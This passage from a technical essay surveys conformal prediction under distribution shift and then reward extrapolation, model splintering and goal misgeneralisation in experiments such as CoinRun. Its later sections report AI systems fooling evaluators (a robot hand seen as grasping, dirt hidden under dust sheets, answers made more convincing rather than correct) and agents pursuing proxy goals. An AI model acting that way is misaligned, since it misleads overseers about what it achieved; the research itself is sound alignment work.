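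*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* proposes a way to find such groups for classifiers. The user splits a small labelled sample from deployment into two parts, using the first to train an audit model that predicts whether the old classifier's answer is correct and the second for calibration. In the flu clinic, if the classifier answers "flu" and the audit model gives that answer a 70% chance of being correct, flu gets a probability of 0.7 and no flu gets 0.3. Conformal prediction with these probabilities has marginal coverage no matter how poor the audit model is.

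Another version of the method guarantees coverage separately for each group of cases, with groups set by chosen cut-offs in the audit model's output. This protects users against a classifier that is reliable on familiar cases and fails on the rest. If the groups are defined by the classifier's true reliability instead, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the share of cases the audit model puts in the wrong group, and most for small groups. The method also needs separate labels for calibration and for training the audit model. With 18 new ratings, nine would have to go to calibration, and the other nine would be of little use for training.

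### A valid threshold for every class

Han and colleagues work out how many labels a user needs for class-conditional coverage, with a separate threshold for each of K classes and all thresholds valid at once with probability 1−δ. Their procedure allows each class a failure probability of δ/(2K), so a class with m new labelled cases gets a finite threshold only if

(1−α)ᵐ ≤ δ/(2K).

With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a single class needs 36 labels. This is more than the 29 calculated earlier because of the factor of 2. With 60 classes, each class needs 74 labels, or 4,440 in total.

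A finite threshold can still be much higher than necessary. Han and colleagues prove that, at a fixed confidence level, bringing every threshold within ε of the lowest valid one takes on the order of ε⁻² log K labels per class, or K ε⁻² log K in total. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many labels. The log K factor arises because all K thresholds must be accurate at once. Each threshold's chance of being off by more than ε shrinks exponentially with the number of labels per class, so about log K times as many labels keep the chance that at least one is off from growing with K.

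The theorem gives an upper and a lower limit. The upper limit requires that scores not be too sparse just above the correct threshold. The lower limit describes the worst case for users who fix the number of labels per class in advance, even if they have unlimited old labels and unlimited unlabelled deployment inputs.

Users who can't choose the class of the cases they label need more labels. In a simulation with 345 classes, Han and colleagues calculated a quota of 91 labels per class, or 31,395 in total. When they drew that many cases at random from a population in which some classes were ten times as common as others, an average of 59% of the thresholds were still infinite.

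If the shift is mild, calibrating on a large old sample can work better than calibrating on a small new one. Han and colleagues tested this on recordings of 60 human movements, with different people in the old and new data. Thresholds calibrated on the old data, one per class, gave an average coverage of 79.3% in the worst tenth of classes. Thresholds from 19 new labels per class gave 75.7%, with larger prediction sets. The new thresholds overtook the old ones only at about 42 labels per class. The high-confidence procedure produced sets 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration on the same labels when there were 79 labels per class, and 2.25 times as large when there were 149.

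### Correcting the level as labels arrive

In some settings a label follows every prediction. A forecaster, for example, learns the next day what a share price did. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use this feedback to adjust the error rate. Their method starts with α₁ = α, forms the set for case t at level 1−α_t, and then updates

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

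where err_t is 1 if the set missed the label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next set, and each hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss.

Adding up the updates over T cases gives

α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ(αT − number of misses).

The left side can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Whenever α_t is below 0, the set contains every label, so there is no miss and α_t rises. Whenever it is above 1, the set is empty and α_t falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1+γ, and rearranging the equation gives

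|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1−α₁) + γ) / (γT).

This argument uses no property of the data, so it holds under any kind of shift. But the bound is loose over short periods. With the values above, it is 181/T, which allows a deviation of 18 percentage points after 1,000 labels and one point after 18,100. A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the sets fluctuate more.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over the whole stream, not to any particular prediction, which is why Barber and Tibshirani call it weaker. A rule that returned every label nine times and then no label the tenth time would satisfy it.

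This can go wrong for the robot if the developers apply the method to the weighted errors from the old buildings. None of these errors exceeds 3, but an interval of ±3 covers only 75% of rooms in the new building. To bring misses down to 10%, the method has to return every possible reward for about 60% of rooms and an interval of nearly ±3 for the rest. The developers can fix this by continually adding recent cases to the calibration sample, as Gibbs and Candès recommend, so that it includes errors above 3.

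Gibbs and Candès did this when they predicted the daily volatility of share prices from the previous 1,250 trading days. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, intervals with a fixed level lost coverage during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive intervals' coverage, averaged over two-year windows, stayed as close to 90% as it would if each interval had an independent 10% chance of missing. The adaptive method performed well on all 12 stocks they examined. But share prices provide labels automatically every day, while an inspector would have to rate every room the robot cleans, and each correction would come only after a miss.

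### Weights plus a higher level

Without new labels, the developers have to assume something about the change. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, correct for the shift in inputs with the usual weights and assume only that the distribution of labels at each input has changed by no more than a set limit. They then raise the quantile level enough to keep the coverage guarantee for every change within that limit.

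The calculation is simplest when the limit applies to the total variation distance,

½ Σ_y |q(y | x) − p(y | x)|,

which is the most that the probability of any event can change. Suppose it is at most ρ at every input. If a prediction set at input x would contain the label with probability β under the old relation, it contains the label with probability at least β−ρ under the new one. Averaging over deployment inputs, the change in the relation costs at most ρ in coverage. Weighted conformal prediction at level 1−α+ρ guarantees that much coverage under the old relation, and so at least 1−α under the new one.

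In the robot example, ρ = 0.05 raises the required level from 90% to 95%. The weighted 95% quantile of the errors is 2.7, so the interval grows from ±2.4 to ±2.7. With ρ = 0.1, the required level is 100%. No finite threshold reaches it because of the new case's own weight, so the prediction set is the whole line. An interval of ±3 would be enough, but we can't establish from a finite sample that errors never exceed 3.

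(Ai and Ren state that the guarantee holds for total variation if α is at least ρ/2. With the factor of ½ in their definition, the condition should be that α is at least ρ.)

The actual change is much larger than either value of ρ. In rooms under renovation, the old and new error distributions share half of their probability, so the total variation distance is 0.5. The error distribution has not changed in ordinary rooms, so the average distance over the new building is 0.25, well above α. With ρ = 0.05, the developers' interval would cover 71% of rooms, only slightly more than the 67.5% covered without the adjustment.

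Developers can also leave the threshold unchanged and accept a lower guarantee. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that a shift of at most ρ in total variation lowers marginal coverage by at most ρ. It also gives a similar bound for a single calibration sample, with a margin for sampling error. In the robot example, the weighted error distribution is still 0.25 from the true one in total variation, so coverage must be at least 65%, close to the actual 67.5%.

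### Other ways to measure the change

Total variation is one of a family of measures called f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the ratio between new and old probabilities. For any of them, Ai and Ren need to know how low the new coverage z can be if the old coverage is β. They can ignore everything about the labels except whether the set contains them, because grouping outcomes never increases an f-divergence. The answer, g(β), is therefore the smallest z for which

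β f(z/β) + (1−β) f((1−z)/(1−β)) ≤ ρ,

and the raised level is the β at which g(β) = 1−α. For total variation, f(u) = ½|u−1|, the left side is |z−β| and g(β) = β−ρ, as before. For the chi-squared divergence, f(u) = (u−1)², and

g(β) = β − √(ρβ(1−β)).

With this divergence, the raised level is below 100% for every finite ρ, so a large enough sample always gives a finite interval. For ρ = 0.1 in the robot example, the level is 96.1% and the interval is ±2.77.

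This apparent improvement on total variation comes from a stronger assumption. The chi-squared divergence is infinite if anything that used to be impossible can now happen. Errors above 3 never occurred under the old ratings, so no finite ρ covers the change in the new building. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Ai and Ren use in their experiments, is infinite under the same condition. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. Under a finite bound on either divergence, old errors can become more or less common, but new ones can't appear.

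The function g comes from *Robust Validation*, which applies it to inputs and labels together. The user needs no deployment inputs or weights, but must assume that the whole deployment distribution is within ρ of the calibration distribution, so ρ must also cover the shift in inputs. Suppose the new building differs from the old ones only in its mix of rooms. The chi-squared divergence between the old and new error distributions is then 1.14. Developers who knew this would raise the level to 99.2% and get an interval of ±2.77, whereas weighting achieves the target with ±2.4.

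Another way to limit the change is to bound how far each score can move. *When Environments Shift* (2026) describes one such measure, the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, under which a share ρ of the scores may change by any amount and the rest may move by at most ε. The threshold is then the 1−α+ρ quantile plus ε. In the robot example, stretching the range of renovation errors from 0–3 to 1–5 matches every old error to a new one that is at most two points larger. With ε = 2 and ρ = 0, the threshold is 2.4 + 2 = 4.4, which covers 92.5% of rooms in the new building.

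This is the only limit tried here that includes the actual change and still gives a finite interval. It is also easier to discuss with inspectors, who may have a view on whether any rating could have changed by more than two points but probably not on the size of a KL divergence.

### Experiments with separate and joint limits

Ai and Ren compared their method with ordinary, weighted and joint robust conformal prediction. In their simulation, errors of more than 1.86 standard deviations become 1.59 times as common at deployment, which is a shift with a KL divergence of 0.01. Ordinary and weighted intervals both fell short of the 90% coverage target. Ai and Ren's method came very close to 90% when they set ρ to its true value.

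That closeness is partly due to the simulation's design. For ρ = 0.01, the method raises the level from 90% to 93.7%, and 93.7% of the old errors were below 1.86 standard deviations. The simulated change is almost exactly the worst the limit allows. A typical change of the same size would leave the intervals wider than necessary.

The joint method often returned infinite intervals. Under the largest input shift in the simulation, the KL divergence between the old and new inputs is 0.64, so a joint limit has to be 0.65 instead of 0.01. This raises the level to 99.994%, and a finite threshold at that level requires about 17,000 calibration cases, but Ai and Ren had 1,000.

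They then used three real datasets, with a target of 80% and 100 random splits of each:

| Prediction | Calibration population | Deployment population |
|---|---|---|
| A student's outcome after an educational intervention | 3,384 students who received it | 7,007 students who did not |
| Whether a person earns more than $50,000 | 103,021 people in New York | 4,899 people in South Dakota |
| Willingness to share headlines about COVID-19 | 811 participants in a study | 1,583 participants in its replication |

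For the students, Ai and Ren generated outcomes from a model fitted to real data, then withheld two features so that the relation between the remaining features and the outcome would differ between the groups. For the income task, they drew 2,000 people from each state in every split.

In all three tasks, ordinary and weighted intervals fell short of the 80% coverage target. Weighting helped somewhat in the income and headline tasks, which suggests both kinds of shift were present. The joint method covered far more than 80%, with much larger sets. Ai and Ren's method came close to the target for a wide range of ρ up to 0.04, which corresponds to levels of up to about 90%.

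In these results, moderate allowances were enough for a move between two states and for a replication with new participants. But Ai and Ren knew which values of ρ worked because they had labels from the deployment population. A user without those labels could compute the same intervals for each ρ but would have no way to choose among them.

### Gradual change and recent cases

If labels keep arriving while the world changes slowly, recent cases are a better guide than old ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each calibration case a fixed weight between 0 and 1, chosen before seeing the data, that reflects how much the user trusts it. These weights don't estimate a likelihood ratio. If the cases are independent, coverage is at least

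1 − α − 2 Σ_i w̃_i · d_TV(case i, new case),

where w̃_i is the normalised weight and d_TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two cases, inputs and labels together. A sharper version compares only the scores, so changes that don't affect the model's errors cost nothing. And if nothing has changed, every distance is zero and the weights do no harm to coverage.

Suppose each case has 0.99 times the weight of the one after it. If the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 in total variation with each new case, the loss of coverage is at most 2 × 0.0001/(1 − 0.99), or two percentage points. After a sudden change, the loss is at most 0.99ᵏ, where k is the number of labelled cases since the change. This bound is 37 points after 100 cases and drops below five points after about 300. The guarantee returns only because new labels replace the old ones, as when developers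 start again with ratings from the new building.

Barber and colleagues tested the weights in simulations of concept shift with no change in the inputs. They also tested them on Australian electricity data from 1996 to 1999, where the task is to predict how much power flows between two states. The target coverage was 90%.

| | Unweighted | Recent cases weighted more | Regression also weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
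| Simulation, two sudden changes | 83.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Simulation, gradual drift | 83.8% | 88.8% | 90.7% |
| Electricity data | 85.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| Electricity data in random order | 89.9% | 90.8% | 90.8% |

Shuffling the electricity data makes them exchangeable, and the unweighted method then reaches its target, so the shortfall in the original order comes from changes over time. On the original data, fitting the regression mainly to recent cases also narrowed the intervals to a width of 0.527, compared with 0.565 for the unweighted method.

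### Changes that leave the ranking intact

*Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (Wang and Qiao, 2025) allows the probability of a class at each input to change by any amount, provided that ranking the inputs by this probability gives the same order as before. If smokers were more likely than non-smokers to have a disease in the old population, they must also be more likely to have it in the new one. Formally, the old probability of a class is a strictly increasing function of the new one. The old classifier then still ranks patients correctly, and only the thresholds need to change.

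Wang and Qiao set those thresholds by combining many old labelled cases with a few new ones. They weight each case by how much more likely its input is, given its class, at deployment than in calibration. Users need the new labels to estimate this ratio, because unlabelled inputs aren't enough. The coverage proof depends on these ratios and not on the ranking assumption. The ranking assumption keeps the sets small, because it makes the old classifier's scores as useful as new ones would be.

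In a simulation with three classes and a 90% target, their method covered 93.2% of cases with the true ratios and 90.3% with estimated ones. Weighted conformal prediction without new labels covered 86.9% and 81.1%, respectively. On 1,013 maternal health records, with labels altered to fit a slightly weaker version of the assumption, their method covered 89.8% and weighted conformal prediction covered 83.4%.

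Ordinary conformal prediction on the new labels alone covered 88.5% in the simulation and 85.4% on the health records. Wang and Qiao attribute the low coverage to the small number of new cases. But a small calibration sample should make the sets larger rather than lower their average coverage, so some detail of the implementation may have put this method at a disadvantage.

The assumption fails for the robot. In the old buildings, a room with its tools put away was more likely to get a high rating than one with tools lying about, but now it is less likely. The sets could still reach their coverage with correct ratios, but they would have to be large because the old model ranks these rooms in the wrong order.

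Siahkali and colleagues assume that the inputs in each class can move only a limited distance and that each class remains as common as before. The limit on movement suits sensors, whose physical design may restrict how far a reading can drift. The method uses the classifier's own predictions as labels for the deployment inputs. In the basic version, coverage is at least 1−α minus the classifier's loss on old data and minus a term proportional to the limit.

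In a test on images of handwritten digits with an 80% coverage target, an improved version's coverage fell from 90.1% to 75.7% and then to 52.5% as the images became more distorted. Coverage with old calibration fell from 72.1% to 37.2% and then to 23.9%. The guarantee also weakens as the shift grows, so it offers very little to a user who expects a large shift.

### Who supplies the limit?

| Method | What the user has to supply | Evidence that could support it |
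|---|---|---|
| Ai and Ren | The largest change in the labels at any input | New labels for every kind of input |
| *Robust Validation* | The largest change in the distribution of scores | New labels, or the sizes of past shifts |
| Barber and colleagues | Low weights for cases unlike the new one | A steady supply of recent labels |
| Wang and Qiao | An unchanged ranking, and a ratio for each class | New labels for the ratios |
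| Siahkali and colleagues | The farthest that inputs in a class can move | Knowledge of the sensor |

In most rows of the table, the evidence is new labels. Wang and Qiao leave validating their ranking assumption to future work. *Robust Validation* includes a procedure for estimating plausible amounts of shift, but calls it "still heuristic". Barber and colleagues say users need only a qualitative idea of how the data change, for example that the drift is gradual. They leave open whether a user could tell from a particular dataset that coverage is likely to hold.

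Ai and Ren suggest estimating ρ from a small labelled sample, and prove that the guarantee holds if the estimate is at least as large as the true value. But the true value is the largest divergence at any input, and a small sample contains few or no cases of each kind. They list how to find an upper limit on ρ from such a sample as an open problem. For users with no new labels, they suggest trying a series of values, which shows how large a change the conclusion could withstand but doesn't measure the actual change. If the robot's developers can't use an interval wider than ±2.7, their guarantee holds only up to ρ = 0.05.

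A few new ratings can expose a limit that is much too low. If ρ = 0.05 were right, the interval of ±2.7 would miss at most 10% of rooms, and seven or more misses among 29 newly rated rooms would happen only about 2% of the time. The interval misses 29% of rooms, so the developers would see seven or more misses about 77% of the time and would otherwise keep the low limit. The same 29 ratings could have given them a new threshold directly, with 95% confidence and no assumption about how the inspectors' standards had changed.

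## Is extending a reward to novel situations covariate shift or concept shift?

New ratings protect the robot's developers against a change in standards, but only in rooms that inspectors can visit and judge. Developers often want a learned reward to extend to situations that nobody has rated. The guarantee they can get there from the old cases depends on whether the new situations differ only in their inputs or also in how those inputs relate to the reward.

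### When the features behind a reward come apart

In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, describes an AI whose reward comes from labelled pictures of people. In the training data, every picture of a smiling person has the word "happy" written on it, and every other picture has "sad". The AI then gains the ability to change the writing and produces pictures of unsmiling people marked "happy". The training labels don't determine whether these pictures deserve a reward, because the expression and the word always agreed in training.

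Armstrong calls this model splintering, meaning that the features used to define a goal stop fitting the world. He calls the remedy concept extrapolation, which his guide to the *concept extrapolation key posts* defines as the skill of safely extending a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training situation to a more general one. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) call splintering ubiquitous, because concepts shift as the world changes, and argue that AI alignment requires a way to deal with it.

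The cases lie on a continuum. At one end, a car in a new colour is obviously still a car. At the other, the whole description of the world changes, as when physicists moved from Newtonian mechanics to relativity. Some concepts have one clear successor after such a change, as energy did, even though relativistic energy is not exactly the same thing as Newtonian energy. Other concepts have several successors. The everyday idea of temperature led both to a physical quantity, the rate at which energy changes with entropy, and to the study of how hot or cold people feel.

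Armstrong treats a model of the world as a set of features and a probability distribution over their values. A simple model of a gas has pressure, volume and temperature as features, and the ideal gas law relates them. A better model adds the kinds of atom in the gas, and physicists can check whether it reproduces the old predictions once they average over the added detail.

A further problem is that a reward function written in the old features can have many versions in the new ones. In the picture example, "1 for a happy picture" could become 1 for a smile, 1 for the word "happy", or any weighted average of the two. These versions agree on every training picture, but the reward splinters when pictures appear on which they disagree.

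Unlabelled data can reveal such disagreements. In Armstrong's example, each image shows two handwritten digits, one above the other. Images of two zeros are labelled "zero" and images of two ones are labelled "one", so the label could refer to the top digit, the bottom digit, or any one of hundreds of small pieces of a curve. If the AI then meets many images with a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom, or between left and right if the images combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another. But the new images don't show which interpretation of the label is correct, just as unrated rooms contain no information about the conditional ratio r.

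### Four ways for the relation to change

The input may omit a variable that matters, as in the examples of the wet paint and the builders' wishes. An AI that received only the word on each picture would have the same problem, because "happy" used to appear with a smile and no longer does.

A labeller's ratings can also differ from the true reward. Suppose the inspectors rate rooms from photographs, and the robot in the new building sweeps dirt under the builders' dust sheets. The old rooms had no dust sheets, so a room that looked clean was clean. Now dirty rooms get high ratings. The relation between photograph and rating may not have changed, and in that case a prediction set can cover 90% of the ratings and still fail to contain the true reward. Collecting 29 new ratings doesn't help, because the inspectors make the same mistake each time.

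Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite a case in which people judged from video whether a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball. They sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré write the true value of a behaviour as a sum over its features, multiplying each feature's worth to the evaluator by the degree to which the feature is present. The feedback is the same sum, but with the degree to which the evaluator *believes* each feature is present. If a grasp is worth 1 and the evaluator mistakes a hand in front of the ball for a grasp, the feedback is 1 but the true value is 0.

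If developers knew what the evaluators believed, they could attribute the feedback to the grasp the evaluators thought they saw. Lang and Forré prove that a complete model of the evaluator's beliefs is enough to recover the true values from the feedback. They acknowledge that nobody can model human beliefs this precisely, and propose looser models that might work instead.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "goal misspecification" for cases in which developers give a model a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the one they intend. It describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at answering correctly.

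Feedback that is always correct in training doesn't remove the problem. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Developers can check its answers about these measurements but not about sunshine, which the reports don't record. An honest system would give its best estimate, while another system might give whatever answer its evaluators would judge to be true. As long as the evaluators judge correctly, both systems earn the same reward.

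Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that uses only feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system. The theorem doesn't show how likely such training is to fail, and it doesn't cover methods that also examine a system's internal workings.

People's values can change too. One of Armstrong's favourite examples runs from the statement that "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He considers this a successful extrapolation, because a fairly straight line leads from one to the other, even though the result seems to contradict what the authors meant. For a prediction set it would have been a failure. Suppose someone had calibrated a model of moral judgement on the opinions of the men who signed the declaration in 1776. The proposal that women should vote was the same input in 1920 as in 1776, but the distribution of judgements about it had changed. (The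 conclusion depends on whose judgement is the label. If the label is what the signers would have thought, nothing has changed.)

Finally, the reward for a novel situation may not exist yet. Suppose a heating system earns reward for keeping a home warm. In the homes where its developers calibrated it, the thermometer reading always matched how warm people felt. A radiant heater then makes people feel warm in cool air. If the residents know at once whether they care about the air temperature or about feeling warm, the reward was already settled and a few questions will reveal it. But they may never have thought about it, and their answers may depend on how someone asks. In that case, they are deciding the reward as they answer rather than reporting one that already existed.

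Armstrong expects this to be common. He sees human values as pieces of preference from many real and imagined situations, which often contradict each other when people try to formalise them. He denies that there is a "true essence of human value" behind them. Where no true label exists, no prediction set has any coverage, not even the set of all possible rewards. A moral realist could answer that a true value exists whether or not anyone has worked it out, but developers who cannot observe it still have no labels for calibration.

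### One reward function for every state

Calling any of this concept shift is open to a serious objection. Let s be the complete state of the world, and suppose one true reward function R assigns a value to every possible s. The reward in a novel state is R(s), as it was before anyone encountered that state. So q(y | s) = p(y | s), and novelty changes only how often each state occurs, which is covariate shift by definition.

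Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, usually make this assumption. For example, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines the reward on all valid states and actions and keeps it fixed when the agent's environment changes.

The objection also accounts for most of the examples. The expression on a face, the dirt under the dust sheet, the date, and everyone's opinions are all part of the state s. The inspectors' ratings are faulty measurements of a reward that hasn't changed. Only the example of the undecided reward conflicts with the assumption, because R then has no value for some states.

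But a reward model never receives s. It receives some features x, while other parts of the state that affect the reward, z, are missing from its input. The distribution of rewards given x is an average over the possible values of z. In calibration it is

P(Y | x) = Σ_z P(Y | x, z) · P(z | x).

The objection guarantees that P(Y | x, z) stays the same, but P(z | x) can change. At deployment, therefore,

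Q(Y | x) = Σ_z P(Y | x, z) · Q(z | x).

The two sums are guaranteed to be equal only if z has no effect on the reward once x is known, or if the distribution of z at each x is unchanged. Otherwise, concept shift can occur in the features the model receives even when the relation between the full state and the reward is fixed.

Suppose the cleaning robot removes objects it finds on the floor. The true reward is 8 for removing a scrap and 2 for removing a tool. The reward model's input records that there is an object but not what it is. Tools make up 1% of the objects in the calibration data and 60% in the new building.

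| Object | Share in calibration | Share at deployment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap | 99% | 40% | 0.404 |
| Tool | 1% | 60% | 60 |

The reward model predicts a reward of 8 for taking away any object, so its error is 0 for scraps and 6 for tools. Since 99% of the calibration errors are 0, the threshold is 0 and the prediction set contains only the number 8. At deployment, this set contains the true reward 40% of the time. If objects on the floor are as common in the new building as in the old ones, every weight w(x) is 1 and weighting changes nothing, even though the true reward for taking away a tool has not changed.

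### Adding the missing variable

The developers can restore covariate shift by adding an input variable z that records whether each object is a tool. Without z, the last column of the table gives values of the conditional ratio r(x, y), which nobody can estimate without new ratings. With z, the same numbers are likelihood ratios of the input, w(x, z), which the developers can estimate by counting tools in the new building.

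The weighted guarantee then holds, but it depends on very few cases. A calibration sample of 1,000 objects contains about 10 tools, each with a weight of 60, and 990 scraps, each with a weight of 0.404. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 36,160, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/36,160, or about 28. The scraps hold only 40% of the weight, so the threshold rises from 0 to 6 and the prediction set includes both 2 and 8. If the developers also retrain the reward model with the new variable, it can learn to give tools a 2, and the set then needs to include only that correct value.

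With a smaller sample, the failure would be visible. If the sample had 100 objects, about one of them a tool, a new tool would hold 60/160 = 37.5% of the total weight, so its set would contain every possible reward. If the old buildings had no tools on their floors at all, the ratio would be 0.6/0, which is undefined, and the developers would have no evidence about the variable's effect even though they knew exactly which variable mattered.

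Adding a variable makes it more plausible that the relation to the reward stays fixed, but usually makes overlap worse. If a second, independent variable also went from 1% to 60%, the effective sample size of 1,000 cases would drop from 28 to about one. The complete state s also includes the date. Every calibration case is older than every deployment case, so no deployment state can occur under P, and the likelihood ratio is infinite for all of them. The objection is correct about s, but weighting by s gives a prediction set that always contains every reward.

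Developers need a description in between, with enough variables that the omitted ones don't matter but few enough that old and new cases still overlap. For floor objects, "tool or scrap" is one such description. But to choose it, the developers must already know what the reward depends on, which is what they wanted the reward model to learn.

### Sorting novel situations

The table sorts novel cases by what has changed in the world and what the input records.

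| Novel case | Type of problem | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs in a new mix, with everything that matters recorded | Covariate shift | Weighting |
| An unrecorded variable that matters becomes more or less common | Concept shift | Recording it in old and new cases, or new ratings |
| People come to value the same thing differently | Concept shift | New ratings |
| Ratings part from the true reward | Concept shift, though the ratings may not show it | A better way to measure the true reward |
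| A recorded feature, or combination of features, that never occurred before | Lack of overlap | Ratings of such cases |
| Nobody has settled what the reward should be | No label to cover | A decision |

An unsmiling person marked "happy" can be a case of either lack of overlap or concept shift, depending on what the input contains. If it contains both the expression and the word, the combination never occurred in training, so the problem is lack of overlap. If it contains only the word, the input looks like those seen in training, and the problem is concept shift. The developers don't know the reward in either case, but they can detect only the lack of overlap from the inputs. Recording more features is therefore worthwhile even when nobody has labels for the new combinations, because it can make a hidden failure detectable.

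More than one row can apply at once. A new building might contain kinds of objects that the robot has never encountered and that the inspectors there can't judge. The developers would then need both new cases and a better way to rate them.

Without overlap between the old and new situations, the old cases can't guarantee that a learned reward will extend correctly, though it still may. Armstrong thinks that how easily concepts extend is much more an experimental question than a theoretical one. The best-known experiments use a simple video game.

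### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player starts on the left and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. The agent's only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

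This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. The reward in this experiment was correct throughout, so it was not misspecified. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward on every training level.

In the table's terms, the main problem is lack of overlap. The reward function is fixed, but levels with the coin elsewhere had probability zero in training. Someone who recorded only whether the agent reached the end would see concept shift, because reaching the end always earned the reward in training and now usually doesn't.

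Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. That small share also creates overlap. If deployment consists entirely of levels with randomly placed coins, each such training level has a weight of about 50, and 100,000 levels have an effective sample size of about 2,000. (Langosco and colleagues used no weights. The agent simply trained on the mixture.)

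The agent has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The critic is the more similar of the two to a reward model. Langosco and colleagues compared its predictions on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. An interval of fixed width around these predictions would therefore be in almost the same place with or without a coin.

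The actor had learned yet another goal. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent kept moving right and passed through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's predictions were highest just before the wall. The actor and critic had been trained together on the same reward but extended it in different ways.

The other environments had similar results. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent had learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it followed colour rather than shape.

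*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication of the CoinRun result. It also reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level. Most of the test positions had never occurred in training, so no weighting could have guaranteed this success.

### One bit of human feedback

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied concept extrapolation to the same game. Their agent, ACE, which uses a proprietary algorithm, learned from training levels with the coin on the right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward, and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each. It used these images to produce two hypotheses about the reward, one corresponding to reaching the end of the level and the other to getting the coin.

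In one version, a person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each hypothesis and picked the right hypothesis, which the agent then trained on for 100,000 steps. In another, nobody chose, and the agent maximised the average of the two hypotheses. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
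| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose | 71.70% |

The standard agent did only 3.63 percentage points better than random moves to the right, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that even this gain may come from avoiding monsters and lava. The ACE agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, which the standard agent didn't do in the same situation.

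The claim that the agent used no new reward information in the new environment is true of the version that averaged the hypotheses, but the best result depended on one bit of human feedback, a label that takes very little effort to provide. As with the two-digit images, unlabelled data showed where the hypotheses disagreed, and a person had to say which was right. The averaging also worked partly because the two goals rarely conflict in CoinRun, where an agent can often collect the coin on its way to the end. The robot cannot both leave tools in place and tidy them away. The method helps only if the correct reward is among the hypotheses.

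### Measurements since 2025

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how many training levels must distinguish the true goal from its proxy for an agent to learn the true goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals require different behaviour in 1% of training levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy then loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training never reaches the exact optimum, so it may well stop at such an agent, which can fail badly if the goals require different behaviour in nearly all deployment levels.

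They tested this in three maze games. Under standard training, agents pursued the proxy until the goals differed in about 10% of levels in two of the games, and about 1% in the third. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

They propose training against an adversary that searches for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. They prove that an agent whose worst shortfall is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of optimal under any deployment distribution over the same levels. An agent that ignores the cheese would do badly whenever the cheese moved, so the adversary would keep choosing those levels. This has a similar effect to giving rare levels more weight, but developers don't need to know the deployment distribution.

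In practice the adversaries usually helped. When the most flexible adversary was given the exact best possible return, agents learned the true goal in all three games, even when only 0.001% of the original levels separated the goals. When the adversary had to estimate the best return from experience, it did worse than standard training in the most complex game. If no original level separated the goals, the adversary could help only if it could edit levels to create ones that did.

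The method also requires a reliable reward signal in the levels that the adversary finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a reward function may be misspecified in exactly these unusual cases. For the cleaning robot, the adversary would choose which rooms the inspectors rate next, but the inspectors would still have to rate them correctly.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether developers can predict how an agent will extend its goal. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Some agents had a single goal, and others learned one goal and then another. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

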